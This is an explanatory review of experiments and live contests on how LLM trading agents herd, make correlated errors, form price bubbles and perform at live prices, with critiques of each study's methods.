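The remaining decisions were mostly refusals to trade. Hansen and Lee used simulation to estimate the human figures in the last two rows because the 2009 study didn't break them down this way.

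The agents never herded, but that was because most of them made the mistake of ignoring the earlier trades. In one round of version 2, there had been three more purchases than sales, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 with a good tip and 30 with a bad one, which would be correct if nobody had traded yet. The correct values were 96 and 83, so it should have bought with either tip.

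This omission explains the results in both versions. In version 1 the price moves fast, and once it passes 70, an agent that never values the asset above 70 sells regardless of its tip, which produces the trades against the crowd. In version 2 the price passes 70 only when purchases outnumber sales by six, which can hardly happen in eight rounds, so an agent that ignored everyone else would follow its tip almost every time. Hansen and Lee call following one's tip "rational", so this agent would get a nearly perfect score, even though copying others was more profitable in 37 percent of the agents' decisions.

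The professionals didn't exploit these opportunities much either. They copied profitably in about 4 percent of decisions, when they could have done so in 40 percent.

When Hansen and Lee told the agents when copying was optimal, the agents copied in 47 percent of decisions, and their average expected payoff in version 2 rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. So the agents can follow a crowd if someone else works out when copying is optimal, though even then they missed many of the opportunities.

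One change to the colors of the tips also produced some herding. The models followed the tips just as reliably with green for good and red for bad as with the original white for good and blue for bad. With red for good and green for bad, the share of decisions that followed the tip fell from 99 to 51 percent, and about 9 percent went with the crowd. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected.

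### When agents know how reliable others are

Hansen and Lee's agents had to work out what earlier trades revealed. Models do use other people's choices when the prompt states how reliable those choices are. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) describes a test of nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the investment task, the model saw one fact about a startup and the decisions of one to three other analysts, and the prompt stated that each of these was right 70 percent of the time.

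The researchers then estimated how much weight the models gave each piece of information when stating their confidence, where 1 is the correct weight. The models gave their own information a weight of 0.85 and the analysts' decisions about 0.71, so they relied on others slightly less than they should have. In a legal task, where each piece of information was right only 55 percent of the time, they gave their own information 0.81 and others' decisions about 1.55, so they relied on others too much.

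The error in the second result is small. A weight of 1.55 amounts to treating an expert who is right 55 percent of the time as one who is right 58 percent of the time. The models' choices also fit the weights. When their own information and one other opinion cancelled out, they sided with their own 61 percent of the time in the investment task and 40 percent in the legal one. The researchers attribute the difference to weaker information, but the tasks also differed in subject, so it might instead come from how models handle legal cases.

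Yee and Koh report a herding rate of 0.61 under their rational persona prompt, compared with 0.70 for people, and up to 0.90 for an agent told to value collective wisdom. The right amount of copying depends on how much the crowd knows, so the 0.61 doesn't support their interpretation that models are closer to rational than people are. In the fixed-price example above, a perfectly rational trader copies every time from the third trade on, so copying less often there would be a mistake.

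### Stocks that go viral

Individual investors are known to buy stocks that suddenly attract attention. *Too Smart to be Human* (Garcia, 2026) simulated about a year of trading (252 days) with LLM agents, each given one of six personas. When a stock went viral, buying fell by 45 percent. Five of the personas bought less, while the sixth, designed to chase popular stocks, hardly reacted.

Garcia attributes this mainly to skepticism that the models learned from investment advice. However, agents with the trend-chasing persona cited a surge in trading costs in 61 percent of their explanations for not trading, which suggests that costs rose along with the attention. If so, part of the 45 percent is an ordinary response to higher costs. The simulation also provides little evidence about copying, because attention shows that other people are looking at a stock, not what they have concluded about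 it.

### Runaway cascades

The clearest evidence that agents copy each other comes from a task unrelated to money. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents built on 13 models recommend songs. Each agent saw 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. In some groups, the agents also saw how many recommendations each song had received, and in some of those groups the most recommended songs were listed first.

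Each model ran eight separate groups with counts shown and the songs in random order, eight with counts shown and the songs ranked, and one large group with no counts. The group without counts shows which songs a model favors without them, and differences between groups run under the same conditions show how much the results depend on luck.

Seeing the counts pushed every model away from its independent choices. By the researchers' measure, the average model moved about nine times as far as people did in a 2006 experiment when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ranked. With ranked songs, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did, for all 13 models. Good songs tended to recover among people, whose later choices were closer to independent taste in 15 of 16 groups, but they did not recover consistently among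 the models.

The comparison with humans is loose. People in the 2006 study listened to real recordings and could sample as many as they liked, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. That limit matters because an agent choosing from titles alone has little reason not to start with the popular songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents pick 12 songs, the cascades were weaker, though the pattern remained.

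A more basic reason not to expect the same behavior in a stock market is that popularity raises the price of a share but not of a song. In the earlier example, the rising price stops the third trader from copying. Choosing a song is probably most like the step before trading, when an agent picks a few of several thousand shares to research. A list of the most-bought shares could influence that choice in the same way as the song rankings.

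The way researchers display other people's choices may also exaggerate herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues that models shown a sentence such as "k agents chose A" recognize a classic psychology experiment and give the expected response. When agents talked in a round-table discussion instead, herding shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished. Hashemi and colleagues' counts came from real choices by earlier agents, which partly answers this objection, but the agents still saw only a tally. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a trading simulation that announced how many agents used each strategy, only Qwen switched to the majority strategy more readily when told to lean toward the majority.

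More capable models followed the crowd less in the song experiment. With ranked songs, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its shift away from independent choices was −0.85. GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while the small Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. If this carries over to trading, copying should become less of a problem as models improve.

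### Acting alike without copying

Correlated action may show the opposite pattern. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios in September 2026. The scenarios varied recent price moves, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its fair value. The models answered separately, so none could copy another.

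An agent should buy when the price is below fair value, so two agents that both do so aren't making a shared mistake. Ross and colleagues therefore removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and fair value could explain, then measured how closely the remainders matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general benchmarks matched more closely, and these scores explained 48 or 58 percent of the variation, depending on the benchmark. Whether the two models came from the same developer made no significant difference.

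Both findings need some caution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't 21 independent pieces of evidence. The paper lists two models per developer, so at most three of the pairs could share a developer, which is too few to rule out an effect of sharing one. Models that sensibly adjust their orders after reading an analyst's opinion will resemble each other, so the remainder is not the same thing as error. A weaker model may look more independent just because its answers are more random.

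The evidence of shared mistakes is better in forecasting, where the answers eventually become known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this applies to people too.

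### Why adding agents doesn't help

Independent mistakes cancel out in a large crowd, while shared ones don't. To see how much difference this makes, suppose N agents trade and the part of each agent's order that has nothing to do with fair value has variance σ². Let ρ be the average correlation between any two agents. The variance of their average order is

Var(average) = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N²

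The first term in the brackets adds up the agents' own variances. The second adds the covariance, ρσ², for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Rearranging gives

Var(average) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks toward zero as more agents join. The second part, ρσ², doesn't depend on N, so the variance can't fall below it.

Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and this floor at 0.010, which makes ρ about 0.48.

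| Agents | Variance if independent (ρ = 0) | Variance with ρ = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.000021 | 0.0100 |

Increasing the number of agents from one to ten removes nearly half the variance, but increasing it further to a thousand removes very little more. However many of these agents trade, their combined order varies about as much as the average of two independent agents' orders (1/0.48 is 2.1). Ross and colleagues checked the formula against groups of two to eight models and note that larger populations remain untested.

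### Sound information and false information

The agents' shared leanings can push prices, but whether acting alike does harm depends on what the agents are reacting to. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with one asset, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They mixed LLM agents with traders who bought and sold at random, and measured the average gap between the price and fair value.

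When the agents received a roughly accurate estimate of fair value, the price stayed closer to fair value as the number of agents increased. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The result isn't surprising, since the agents only had to trade toward the estimate in their prompt.

In a second experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary in each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. When fair value rose to 120, an agent that believed the commentary would put it at about 92 to 96, so at a price of 100 it would sell instead of buying. In a market made up entirely of LLM agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward fair value, compared with 54 percent of Haiku's and 68 percent of Gemini's.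 With neutral commentary, the figure was 100 percent for all three.

The test was severe because the commentary was unanimous and constant, whereas real rumors are contradicted more often. It also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so they were partly following an instruction. But the experiment does distinguish copying other agents from reacting to the same information. The agents sold together because each had read the same false claim, and they would have done so even without knowing that other agents existed.

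### Does acting alike count as herding?

*Herding, Momentum, and Reversal in China's A-Share Market* (2026) describes a common distinction between intentional herding, in which traders infer something from what others do, and unintentional herding, in which shared news or constraints lead them to the same decision. Some finance researchers would call both herding, and the two look identical in a record of trades.

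Correlated action differs from herding in the strict sense because each agent still uses its own information. It can also be correct, as when every agent sells after a company announces that it is bankrupt. It becomes a bias only when the agents share a misreading, and testing one agent at a time can't show whether they do. An experimenter can tell correlated action from copying by hiding the agents' trades from each other, since any correlation that remains can't come from copying.

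The distinction changes what Hansen and Lee's result means for markets. Their agents followed their own tips, which the experiment drew separately. With 101 such agents, correct tips would almost always outnumber wrong ones, so the majority would almost always be right. If all 101 instead read one report and interpreted it the same way, they would share one tip, and they would all be wrong together 30 percent of the time. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that widespread use of AI to interpret news could make traders' signals more alike.

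In a 2025 discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Liu asked what would count as private information for an AI, since almost everything it can access is public. One candidate is information about the agent's own customer, such as her age, her debts and how soon she will need the money.

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) presents a mathematical model of an advice market. It assumes the same correlation of 0.48 between models from different providers that Ross and colleagues found, and 40 percent of the variation in agents' views comes from the individual client. In this model, at current chatbot market shares, with one provider at about 80 percent of usage, millions of agents behave like 2.0 independent investors. Spreading customers evenly over a great many providers would raise that only to 3.5. These figures don't independently confirm Ross and colleagues'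 result, because the model assumes it.

Using several models can also add less variety than expected. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a set of trading agents whose managers came from four model families, but managers from all four families delegated research to the same few models. GPT-5.5 did about 60 percent of the delegated work.

Kohli's most useful finding is that market-wide selling in the simulations came from automatic rules around the agents, such as cutting every client's holdings when volatility rises or losses pass 15 percent. The agents' shared opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Agents that checked these rules daily caused extreme price falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which had identical views but reviewed each client about once a month. Adding more AI providers didn't reduce these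 falls, but varying the rules' thresholds, spreading trades over several days and limiting how much the agents could trade at once reduced them by 63 percent.

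## Do markets made up of these agents form bubbles?

Some of these markets form bubbles. In laboratory auctions, most language models keep an asset's price closer to its fundamental value than people do. In another kind of market, where the agents' forecasts set the price directly, several models produced bubbles as large as those people produce, while others kept the price close to fundamental value. When researchers put six different models together in one such market, a bubble formed in about half the runs.

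### An auction and a forecasting market

The auction comes from an experiment Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published in 1988. People traded an asset whose possible dividends they all knew, yet they still bid its price far above its value before the price crashed. Researchers who test language models use the version described earlier for Ouyang and Sui's study. In that version, a share is worth 14 throughout because cash earns 5 percent interest, the dividend averages 0.7 and shares are bought back at 14 at the end.

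All trades in a round happen at one price, the one that lets the most shares change hands. Suppose some agents bid for three shares at 16, two at 15 and four at 14, while others offer two at 13, three at 15 and four at 17. The price is then 15, because five shares can trade at 15 and no more than three at any other price.

| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
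| 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 17 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The price is 15, which is 1 more than the share is worth. The buyers may have misjudged its value, or they may expect to sell it for more in the next round.

Cars Hommes and colleagues published the forecasting market in 2008. Each of six participants advises a pension fund by forecasting the next round's price. They never trade, and the price depends on their average forecast:

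p = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5 percent that cash earns. If investors expect a share to be worth 70 next round and to pay 3, for a total of 73, they should pay 73/1.05 for it now.

If all six forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60, which is the fundamental value. If all six forecast 70, the price is about 69.5. In general,

p − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

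so about 95 percent of any shared error comes true. Only the remaining 5 percent pulls the price back.

The participants earn 1,300 points for an exact forecast, less as the error grows, and nothing if they miss by 7 or more. If five of them always forecast 70 and the sixth always forecasts 60, the asset's correct value, the price is about 67.9. The five miss by 2.1 and earn about 1,187 points each, while the sixth misses by 7.9 and earns nothing.

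Participants in the forecasting market know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work out that the asset is worth 60 (3/0.05), but they don't know the price rule. They can forecast anything up to 1,000, and they learn of that limit only if they try to exceed it. Bubbles can therefore grow much larger than in the auction, where buyers can spend only the cash they have.

### Mostly small bubbles in the auction

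*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) ran the auction for 30 rounds with 20 copies of one model, three times for each of six models. It also ran the auction with people, in 19 markets of about 18 participants each. The table shows the average squared difference between the price and 14, and its square root, which is roughly how far the price typically was from 14.

| Traders | Mean squared error | Typical distance from 14 |
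|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| People | 429.8 | 20.7 |

Prices in the human markets averaged 31 and reached 102 in one market. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, while GPT-3.5 prices rose steadily without crashing. The mean squared error reported for GPT-3.5 may be too high, because the same paper reports that its prices averaged 16.5 and never passed 20, which implies an error of about 7. Either way, the models' prices stayed much closer to the fundamental value of 14 than people's did. People had 20 seconds a round to enter their orders, so haste may explain some of the difference.

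Ouyang and Sui found a much wider spread in 2026. The table shows six of their 14 models, alone and paired with other models.

| Model | Mean squared error alone | Typical distance from 14 | Mean squared error when paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 106.0 | 10.3 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
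| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

The two Llama models are the same size, but one priced the asset about 11 units away from its value and the other priced it almost exactly right. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to how a market of its copies will behave.

The best scores may be weak evidence about how agents trade. In the markets run by Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, every agent's portfolio had nearly the same value. These agents probably hardly traded, because trading would have left them with different amounts of cash and shares, and random dividends would soon have made their portfolios unequal. When nobody trades, the recorded price is the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest offer. Not trading is reasonable for agents that agree on what an asset is worth, but it doesn't show that they would correct a wrong price.

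The two studies found very different errors for the same models. GPT-4o's error was 0.8 in Henning and colleagues' markets and 27.6 in Ouyang and Sui's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.5 and 18.5. The errors were larger in Ouyang and Sui's markets even though the prompt stated that the share was worth 14, while Henning and colleagues' agents had to work out the value from the dividend, the interest rate and the buyback price. Neither paper explains the difference. The earlier study ran only three markets per model, so chance may account for part of it.

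### From perfect pricing to human-sized bubbles

The largest bubbles come from the forecasting market. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 15 models, with six copies of one model forecasting for 50 rounds. Hommes, a coauthor, helped design the original experiment. The paper defines a bubble as a price that stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds.

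| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Agents with biased forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think (7B) | 17 of 17 | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| People (2008) | 5 of 6 | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 6 | 76 | 95 | 100% |
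| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | 60 | 0% |

The other six models never formed a bubble. In the study, an agent counted as biased if its forecasts were wrong in a predictable way, such as its high forecasts always being too high.

The word "bubble" means different things in these studies. Ouyang and Sui use it for any price above the fundamental value, and by that standard GPT-4o-mini also produced a bubble here. For Saxena and colleagues, the auction price would have to exceed 70 to count as a bubble, and only people came close to that.

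Reasoning doesn't necessarily prevent bubbles. Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of 40 with reasoning off, probably because reasoning helps a model fit steeper trends. If the price has gone from 100 to 120 to 144, adding the last increase gives 168, while applying the same 20 percent growth gives about 173. When all six agents use growth rates, the price rises by most of the amount they forecast, and the next forecast starts from a higher price. Consistent with this, the models' explanations in runs with bubbles more often used this kind of extrapolation and less often referred to the fundamental value.

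Saxena and colleagues suggest that mid-level models are the most prone to bubbles because they can extrapolate a curve but don't stick to the fundamental value. This explanation fits the table, but it is based on only 15 models, and o3, a strong reasoning model, produced a bubble every time.

Some of the stronger models may have recognized the experiment. When asked, o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 identified the 2008 paper from its instructions. Memory probably doesn't explain the stable prices, because a model relying on the human results should have forecast a bubble. But Gemini-3-Flash sometimes used the price rule, which wasn't in its instructions, and a model trading in a real market would have no such formula to recall.

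### Mixed markets vary from run to run

Most models either always or never produced a bubble when they were the only model in the market. To test a mixture, Saxena and colleagues put one copy each of six models into the same market and repeated this 50 times, changing only the random seed. Alone, two of the six always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two priced the asset at or near 60 (Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini), and two made biased forecasts without forming bubbles (Gemma and a Llama version of DeepSeek-R1).

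| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Bubble in the first half | 30% |
| Bubble in the second half, after a calmer start | 12% |
| Large swings in both halves, usually several bubbles | 10% |
| Price at or near 60 throughout | 30% |
| Some volatility but no bubble | 18% |

No news or other outside event caused the bubbles. In 12 percent of runs, the first 25 rounds showed little sign of what came next. Outcomes still varied at a lower temperature of 0.3, which makes answers less random, and 55 percent of the 20 runs at that setting had a bubble.

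Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini, which usually priced the asset correctly, must have raised their forecasts too. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 660 even with the other four forecasting 1,000, and it went well above that. Shared errors also accounted for 41 percent of the average squared forecasting error. Like the shared leanings behind the variance floor in the previous section, they don't cancel out when averaged across agents.

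Markets that mix models can still have predictable outcomes. Markets with five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other model formed a bubble every time. In the auction, Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four agents from each of their six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble smaller than those in human markets. Ouyang and Sui's pairings moved prices closer to 14 for some models and further away for others. All these markets were small, with 6 to 24 agents, and *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no studies of how such agents affect markets at scale.

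### Wrong prices without human biases

A bubble doesn't prove that any agent is biased. In the forecasting market, the price can keep rising even if every forecast is exactly right. Suppose the price is 160. To match the 5 percent that cash earns, a share has to return 8, of which the dividend provides 3, so the price must rise by 5. If all six agents forecast 165, the rule gives (165 + 3)/1.05 = 160, and the price continues along this path. The general formula is

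p(t) = 60 + c × 1.05ᵗ

where t is the round and c is any positive number. Economists call this a rational bubble. It lasts only while nobody knows about the limit of 1,000, because nobody would pay 990 for a share that can't keep rising at the required rate.

Saxena and colleagues' data appear to contain an example. o3 formed a bubble in all six runs, but only 22 percent of its agents were detectably biased, and a test found the price rising faster than in a rational bubble in only one run. But the speed of the rise suggests that these weren't rational bubbles. A rational bubble starting at a price of 100 would take about 60 rounds to reach 810, the average peak, and o3's took about eight. The test probably missed this in the other five runs because each run supplied only a few growth rates. Large, erratic errors also make bias harder to detect, so the 22 percent doesn't show that the other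 agents forecast well.

The auction shows more clearly an error that isn't a human bias. Agents running Gemini 1.5 Pro sold the asset down to prices as low as 7, then bid it back up as the end approached. Anyone who bought at 7 and held to the end was certain to receive 14, plus dividends. Henning and colleagues saw nothing this extreme in their human markets and suspect that the model didn't understand the task.

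Instructions can also keep an asset's price away from its true value. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a market with an order book, where unfilled orders can wait for a match in later rounds. The asset was worth $28, and all eight agents ran on GPT-4o. Two had no special strategy, two were optimists, two were speculators, and two were market makers, which offer to buy just below the current price and sell just above it.

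When trading opened at $14, the price climbed toward $28. When it opened at $56, the price stayed well above $28 for all 15 rounds. Lopez-Lira concludes that the agents are better at correcting prices that are too low than prices that are too high. But the market was set up to produce that result. It had two optimists and no pessimists, the market makers quoted prices around the current price, and agents couldn't bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares. The result may not be stable, since a sample prompt in the paper, from a market that opened at $56, shows the price at $28 one round later.

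The agents followed their assigned strategies even when they lost money. A model told to be optimistic may stay optimistic after losses that might make a human optimist give up. A market of such agents can therefore misprice an asset because of the instructions their owners wrote, even if the model itself has no tendency to misprice it.

Prices can also go wrong when there is no prospect of resale to inflate them. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith in which buyers and sellers bargain openly over a simple good. Human traders soon settle near the price at which supply equals demand, but language model agents did so less well.

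### Riding a bubble can pay

An agent can also have good reason to buy an asset that it knows is overpriced. Suppose a share in the auction is worth 14 but costs 20. If the agent sells it for 24 in the next round, it gains 4 on the price and 0.7 in dividends but gives up 1 in interest, for a profit of 3.7. If the price instead falls to 14, the agent loses 6.3. Buying is therefore profitable on average if the chance of the rise is above 63 percent.

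Trades move cash and shares between agents without changing the totals, so whatever one agent gains from riding a bubble, others lose. In Henning and colleagues' mixed auctions, the average final portfolio was worth about 679, the same as if an agent had never traded. Mistral Large's agents finished highest, with 690, and Grok-2's lowest, with 669. GPT-4o, which priced the asset almost perfectly when alone, finished with 671 and would have done better by not trading. These gaps could be luck, since there were only three markets, but they show that pricing an asset correctly doesn't guarantee the highest profit.

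Ouyang and Sui also used DeepSeek to score the agents' notes for deliberate bubble-riding, in which an agent accepts that the asset is overpriced but plans to sell it to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores were about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Some increase was inevitable, because an agent can't correctly call an asset overpriced when it isn't. Still, the notes suggest that some agents bought knowing the price was too high, so telling them the asset's true value wouldn't have stopped them.

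The forecasting market creates a similar incentive, though it rewards accurate forecasts rather than trading profits. Saxena and colleagues put one Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agent among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend when this earned them little. This was the right decision, as the earlier example of five agents forecasting 70 shows.

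| The sixth agent | Its average points per round | The Qwen agents' average | Rounds to reach the peak | Rounds for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

In its explanations, Gemini described what the other forecasters were likely to do next. GPT-5 Mini moved more slowly, at first averaging the trend with the fundamental value, which seems to have slowed the price rise. With six Qwen agents, the price took 6.6 rounds to peak and 8.6 to halve, so adding Gemini mainly made the crash faster. Gemini took no points from the Qwen agents, because each agent's points depend only on its own accuracy, although Saxena and colleagues describe it as exploiting them.

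More reasoning may reduce this kind of speculation without ending it. Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 working paper by Cartea and colleagues on a bubble game, in which players decide in turn whether to buy an overpriced asset in the hope of reselling it. Greater reasoning effort made the models less likely to buy, but some still did. Buying can be rational in such a game if a player has good reason to expect that another will pay more.

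## What happens when agents trade live markets?

In public tests at live prices, most LLM agents have either lost money or made modest gains while share prices were rising. Their trades show some familiar habits, such as buying after prices rise and trading so often that fees wipe out the gains. But these tests mostly measure returns, and no live study appears to have calculated a disposition effect.

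### Alpha Arena

The best-known test is Alpha Arena, a contest that the company Nof1 runs with real money. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency for about 17 days. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price rising or falling. These bets are often several times larger than the amount of money in the account.

According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received recent prices, technical indicators and the state of its account every two or three minutes, but no news and no record of its earlier decisions. It could open a position in any of six coins, hold it or close it completely. Each new position needed a profit target, a stop-loss (a price at which the software sells automatically to limit a loss) and a confidence score.

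Two news reports, ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*, give the same results for the two winning models but differ on the four that lost money.

| Model | Final balance, ForkLog | Final balance, from Protos' profits and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | $12,232 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
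| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | $6,919 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | $4,329 |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | $5,469 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | $3,733 |

On either set of figures, the six models together lost nearly 30 percent of their money. Gemini made 238 trades and Claude only 38. Qwen paid the most in fees, $1,654, and Gemini paid $1,331.

Protos also reports that only 25 to 30 percent of each model's trades made money. A win rate this low can result from the exit plan. In one trade that Nof1 published, Claude bought bitcoin at $108,026 with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. The target was $2,974 above the purchase price, and the stop was $1,665 below it. If the price is equally likely to move up or down at each step, it reaches the target first only 36 percent of the time (1,665/4,639), and the trade still breaks even on average before fees. A plan like this is also the reverse of the disposition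 effect, since it closes losing positions sooner than winning ones.

The clearest sign of a bias came in early trial runs before the contest, when the agents traded too much and took small, quick gains that fees then erased. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions, so the contest doesn't show how often the models would trade without that advice. Qwen consistently reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found no apparent link between confidence and trading performance.

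Another round ended on December 3, 2025. According to the website Aigazine, Grok 4.20 gained about 12 percent in two weeks, while most of the other models lost money. The accounts of Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1, the only two models to profit in the first round, were later worth about 40 percent less than at the start.

### Fifty days of stocks

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models with simulated money at live prices from August 18 to October 24, 2025. The models divided a portfolio among 15 US stocks and cash, and all 21 made money, returning 1.8 to 6.3 percent. The same models also traded on Polymarket, where people bet on the outcomes of events, and 17 lost money. GPT-4.1 had the highest return on stocks but lost 34 percent on Polymarket.

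The models' use of cash tells us more about how they behave. During a rally in technology shares in late August, their average cash holding fell from 17 to 7.5 percent of the portfolio within four trading days. After the market fell sharply on October 10, most of them increased their cash. Extrapolation would produce this pattern, but so would a sensible rule to hold less stock when prices become more volatile, and two episodes are too few to tell which explanation is right.

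Yu and colleagues argue that the agents weren't guessing, because delaying their decisions by several days would have lowered their returns. For stocks, though, a two-day delay would have slightly improved returns, so the evidence that the agents timed their stock trades well is weak.

### Why a short contest can't show bias

An agent in Alpha Arena made thousands of decisions but very few independent bets, because most of the decisions were to keep holding and the coins tend to rise and fall together. Equal bets on six coins with an average correlation of 0.8, which is plausible for cryptocurrencies, are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent bets by the variance formula for correlated agents.

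All the models also traded through the same few weeks. Protos reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money by October 27, a week before the end. If the contest had ended then, DeepSeek would have looked like a much better trader than its final 5 percent gain suggests.

The Sharpe ratio, an investor's annual return above cash divided by the volatility of that return, gives a rough estimate of how long a test of skill would need to be. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of years gives a t-statistic, and values below about 2 could easily be luck. GPT-4.1 had the best Sharpe ratio on stocks in LiveTradeBench, 2.64, but over 50 of the year's 252 trading days its t-statistic was 2.64 × √(50/252), or about 1.2. An agent with a true Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be very good, would need about four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. Even that result would show only that the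 agent made money, which anyone could do by holding shares through a long rise.

The models' own randomness adds more noise. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found that two runs of the same model on the same past prices ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when only the random seed differed. In live trading, Barton and colleagues found that shifting the same set-up's schedule by 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain.

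An agent's trading behavior is easier to measure than its skill. How often it buys after a price rise doesn't depend on what the price does next, so researchers can learn something from a few days of orders. But a short contest may never produce the situation a test needs. For example, if all of an agent's positions fall, researchers can't test whether it sells winners too early.

### Longer tests on past prices

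Replaying past prices gives researchers more data, but a model's training data may include what happened. StockBench, a 2025 benchmark, avoids this by using only the months after the models' training ended. Most agents failed to beat an investor who buys shares and keeps them, according to the summary in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FINSABER, a test covering two decades, most of which are covered in the models' training data.

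Wang's November 2026 study has the most detail on how the agents behaved. Six models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Haiku 5.5, traded 56 large US stocks over three periods, making new decisions every fifth trading day. The table shows the runs in which Wang hid the companies' names and the dates.

| Period | Return on the S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns | Average share of portfolio in stocks |
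|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 rally | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 bear market | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 crash and rebound | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

The agents were cautious in all three periods, which cost them money in the rally and protected them in 2022. Their timing was poor in 2020, when they held 69 percent of their portfolios in stocks at the February peak, 14 percent at the March low and only 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Someone who expected the fall to continue would have traded this way. A careful investor who cut risk as volatility soared might have done the same, although that explanation fits less well with how long the agents kept their stock holdings low.

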